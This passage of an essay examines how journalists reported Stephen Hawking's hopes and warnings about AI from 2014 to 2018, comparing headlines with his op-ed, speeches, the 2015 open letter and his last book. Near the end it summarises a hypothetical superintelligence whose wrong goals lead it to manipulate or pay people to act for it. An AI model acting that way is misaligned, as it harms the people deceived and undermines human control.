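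Michelle Cameron, an English teacher who shared the blogger's interest in a technological future, replied on 19 May in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (2014). Cameron blamed "sensationalist reporting, and scare tactics" for adding to the story, and thought The Independent's standfirst had most troubled some commentators. Hawking and his co-authors, Cameron argued, wanted more discussion of the ethics of creating AI and weren't afraid of something they failed to understand. Armies and banks were already paying for AI research at the time. In an earlier lecture, Cameron added, Hawking had imagined humanity's AI descendants colonising the galaxy. Cameron called naming a fallacy after him "spiteful and unnecessary".

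Cameron was right about the reporting, as the misplaced "worst mistake" shows. But he never mentioned the simplest answer to the charge that Hawking was prejudiced against AI, which was that Hawking had just signed a sentence about AI helping to end war, disease and poverty.

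## What did Hawking say about AI's benefits afterwards, and was it reported?

Hawking continued to express the hope that AI might end disease and poverty, including in his last book. After May 2015 he no longer included ending war among these hopes, and in October 2016 he added repairing the damage that industry has done to nature. Journalists often reported the hope in their articles. At first their headlines mostly gave his warning about AI, but by 2016 and 2017 several included both the hope and the warning.

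| Date | Occasion | Benefits named | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | The op-ed | War, disease, poverty | "would be high on anyone's list" |
| December 2014 | BBC interview | No future benefit | Existing AI has "proved very useful" |
| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research, which he signed | Disease, poverty | "not unfathomable" |
| May 2015 | Talk at a Google conference | War, disease, poverty | "would be high on anyone's list" |
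| October 2016 | Opening of a research centre in Cambridge | Disease, poverty, damage to nature | "surely we will aim" to end the first two, and "perhaps" undo some of the damage |
| November 2017 | Speech to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon | Disease, poverty, damage to nature | As in 2016, without "surely" |
| October 2018 | *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, his last book | Disease, poverty, damage to nature | Ending disease and poverty "is possible" |

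War is missing from the list in the January 2015 letter, but the Future of Life Institute drafted that text, and Hawking put war back in his own talk four months later. In July 2015 he supported another open letter, this time against autonomous weapons. WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) quotes the letter's argument that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the owner's side but risk "lowering the threshold for going to battle". Hawking may have later dropped war because he no longer expected AI to bring peace, but he did not explain the omission in Cambridge or in the book, and the op-ed had warned about the same weapons while still hoping for an end to war.

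His wording also became more definite. The op-ed's benefits sentence was only a ranking of wishes, whereas "is possible" is a claim about what AI can do. He still gave no date or method, so the objections to the op-ed's argument on disease and poverty also apply to the later versions.

### The BBC interview

Hawking's best-known remark on AI comes from a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. The interviewer had asked about his new Intel communication system, which learned how he wrote and suggested his next words. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives his answer at length. He said the "primitive forms" of AI that already existed had "proved very useful", but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It would redesign itself ever faster, he said, and humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", couldn't compete.

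The BBC headlined its own story *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Both headlines were fair, since Hawking mentioned only the benefit of existing software and left out the op-ed's condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The pessimism in this case came from Hawking himself, and the BBC's writer balanced it somewhat by including the "very useful" remark and quoting a more hopeful expert.

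That expert was Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. He said nobody can know whether a machine cleverer than people would leave us "infinitely helped", ignored or destroyed. Hawking used almost the same words in Lisbon three years later, and Computerworld based its headline on them.

### A letter about benefits, reported as a warning

The closest parallel to the press's treatment of the op-ed is its treatment of the letter that the Future of Life Institute released on 11 January 2015. The institute's announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), summarized the letter as a call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable.

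The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), reuses most of the 2014 sentence on AI's benefits. Its signatories again call the potential benefits huge and describe an end to disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". They come closest to a warning when they mention "avoiding potential pitfalls" and insist that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "threat". Hawking later wrote that it was meant to be "informative but not alarmist".

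The signatories also had much more authority on the subject than the op-ed's four authors. They included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

Two headlines drew particular criticism. One was *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), on Nick Statt's report for the technology site CNET, and the other was the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Statt's report began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". It quoted the sentence about huge benefits but replaced the part on disease and poverty with an ellipsis. The BBC's article mentioned disease and poverty and gave a reasonable summary of the letter.

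Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the BBC's headline a falsehood and accused journalists of lying. The headline was certainly misleading, since to "rein in" research is to restrain it and the signatories' letter recommends "expanded research". CNET's headline exaggerated the signatories' real wish to keep AI under human control. But calling this lying goes too far, since carelessness would produce the same headlines, and the BBC's readers could find the hopeful part a few paragraphs down.

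Popular Science also interviewed people behind the letter, which it accused CNET and the BBC of failing to do. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said one purpose was to counter the press's fixation on superintelligence. He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in a way nobody anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. However, the letter's companion document did have a section on the subject. After Elon Musk promised $10 million for the institute's research programme later that week, the Popular Science writer added an update admitting to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

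Other outlets were milder. The headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was accurate enough, though a little one-sided. ITPro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, made the letter sound like a protest, but the article quoted the line about disease and poverty near the end.

The letter is better evidence than the op-ed that the press preferred warnings. The op-ed stressed the dangers, which explains much of its coverage, but the letter did not. But reporters had Hawking's BBC interview from less than six weeks earlier. The BBC and ITPro both mentioned it in their stories, and the BBC placed a video of him above its text, with a caption about humans being "superseded". The reporters seem to have read a mild letter in light of what its most famous signatory had said elsewhere.

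Tegmark (2015), the letter's contact person, complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning "of a robot uprising". He said they did this because fear raises advertising revenue. He offered no evidence about the editors' motives, though the Upworthy experiments suggest that negative headlines attract slightly more clicks.

### Three speeches

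In May 2015 Hawking spoke at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London. A blog's transcript, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), shows that he recited much of the op-ed, including the benefits sentence, which still mentioned war. He also said that computers would need "goals aligned with ours", and that many leading researchers had signed a letter on directing AI to benefit humanity. Near the end he called himself an optimist and hoped for "billions of years of life flourishing in the cosmos".

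Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted him as saying that computers "will overtake humans" within 100 years. The transcript has "are likely to overtake", and the book also has "likely", so Salon probably left out the qualification. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, called the same talk "inspiring" and described it as being about opportunities as well as challenges. Tegmark was sympathetic to Hawking, but the transcript supports his description better than it supports "terrified".

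Hawking gave the next speech on 19 October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre led from Cambridge. There he first added the natural world to his list of possible benefits, saying that people might use AI to undo some of the damage done by industrialisation. He also warned of autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", economic disruption and an AI with "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. He remembered the 2014 op-ed chiefly as a call for research, recalling that he and "a few others" had asked for more of it and saying he was "very glad that someone was listening".

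The University of Cambridge opened its report with the power to eradicate poverty and disease or to hasten the end of civilisation. TechRadar, a technology site, also kept both sides in its headline, promising "the best of times, the worst of times". The Telegraph's report began less evenly, with AI as possibly "the biggest disaster in humanity's history". That phrase isn't in the transcript, although it is a loose paraphrase of half of "the best, or the worst thing". The paper quoted the balanced version in its next sentence and mentioned disease and poverty later. A blogger named Tony then copied the report into a post called *Stephen Hawking Issues Warning About Artificial Intelligence!*

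On 6 November 2017 Hawking addressed the Web Summit by video link. Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) quotes him repeating the three hopes from Cambridge almost word for word. He then said that creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst, and added, "We just don't know."

Several headlines now included both the benefit and the warning. Hallie Detrick's report in the business magazine Fortune was titled *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (2017), and VOA's *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017) put the benefit first. But the headline of Inquirer's *Physicist Stephen Hawking* (2017) included only the claim that AI "could be worst event in history of civilization". Hawking had said this could happen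 unless people learn to prepare for the risks and avoid them. The headline omitted that condition, as some reports had omitted the op-ed's warning sentence. IBTimes UK also chose a warning for its headline, but its article quoted the whole hopeful passage.

The coverage may have been better balanced partly because Hawking himself emphasized the uncertainty by saying "We just don't know." Only a week earlier, as Detrick notes, he had told Wired that AI would eventually replace humans altogether, so the better balance doesn't show that he had become consistently hopeful.

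Some writers also recalled Hawking's hopes for AI when he died the following March. Meyer (2018), in Fortune's *What the Late Stephen Hawking, Who Studied the Universe's Past, Said About Our Future*, wrote that his views on AI "weren't entirely gloomy" and cited his hopes about disease, poverty and climate damage. The Conversation's *Stephen Hawking warned about the perils of artificial intelligence* judged him "less alarmist and more nuanced" than his reputation. It also credited him with believing that even AI without superhuman ability could help eradicate war, poverty and disease. That goes beyond the op-ed, which did not specify how capable the AI would have to be.

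### The last book

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. According to Physics World's *Stephen Hawking's final book*, the book draws on his archive of speeches and articles. Its AI chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, reuses wording from all seven paragraphs of the op-ed and long passages from the 2015 letter and the Cambridge speech.

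The chapter includes the sentence about AI's benefits but splits it up. The claim about civilisation and human intelligence opens the chapter, and the huge potential benefits and the impossibility of predicting them appear after three pages' worth of argument. A short sentence stating that the eradication of disease and poverty "is possible" replaces the old ending about "anyone's list". The line about the biggest event in human history and the warning that it might be the last follow soon after, still separated by a paragraph break.

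Some of the chapter's borrowed wording was not originally Hawking's. In 2014 the BBC's reporter paraphrased him as fearing "the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans", and the chapter repeats those words in the first person. It also repeats Carpenter's hopeful remark to the BBC, that people will stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", as something "others believe". Hawking answers, "I am not so sure." Whoever assembled the passage evidently used the BBC's article as well as Hawking's own texts, so the chapter's exact wording is weak evidence of how he would have put things in 2018.

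The forecast of what AI might bring to the economy also changed, from "both great wealth and great dislocation" in the op-ed to "both great prosperity and equality" in the Zeitgeist transcript and the book. "Equality" may be a slip for "inequality", since "both" suggests a contrast and Hawking thought in October 2015 that technology was driving inequality. If the word is correct, the forecast went from mixed to wholly hopeful.

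Journalists presented the chapter as a set of final warnings. SlashGear titled its article *Stephen Hawking's Final Warnings*, and a columnist in The Washington Times (2018) described the book as shouting "from beyond the grave" that intelligent machines "will soon rule". Hawking had written only that computers were likely to overtake people in the next hundred years. The headline of Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans with weapons* (2018) ends with "we cannot even understand", a phrase from the op-ed four years earlier.

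### The institute's complaint

The Future of Life Institute had its own view of such headlines. On a page called *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, it takes as its example "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". This is the second half of the Daily Mail's headline from May 2014, although the page does not name the newspaper. According to the institute, articles of this kind combine up to three mistakes:

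- **Consciousness.** A driverless car that hits you does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. What matters is what an AI does.
- **Evil.** The worry is competence, not malice. People who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants, and a very capable AI with the wrong goals could treat people in the same way.
- **Robots.** A superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because it could make money and pay or manipulate people to act for it.

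The third criticism fits the Daily Mail's headline best, since the op-ed never mentions robots. The institute was not a neutral critic, since Tegmark co-founded it and Hawking advised it, but its explanation of the risk is a fair account of what Hawking and his co-authors feared. It objects that the headline describes the wrong danger, but does not object to the omission of war, disease and poverty. It comes closest when it remarks that frightening quotations taken out of context can attract more clicks than balanced articles.

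Hawking's wording sometimes worked against the institute's message. An AI with "a will of its own" sounds a lot like the conscious, hostile machine that the institute tells readers not to worry about. He may have meant only that an AI could pursue goals that conflict with ours, a possibility the institute accepts, but a headline writer could understandably have read the phrase more dramatically.

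### The quotation after ChatGPT

The 2014 interview drew new attention after chatbots made AI a daily news subject. On 1 May 2023 the New York Post reported that Hawking had warned of "the end of the human race", and the fact-checking site Snopes (2023) confirmed that he had said it. Snopes discussed the remark alongside that spring's open letter on the dangers of AI and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak about those dangers, which made Hawking appear to have voiced the same fears early.

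Snopes's verdict was correct, because the question was only whether the words were Hawking's. But Snopes began the quotation just after his remark that existing AI had been "very useful". It also quoted his warning from Lisbon but left out his hope, expressed in the same speech, of ending disease and poverty.
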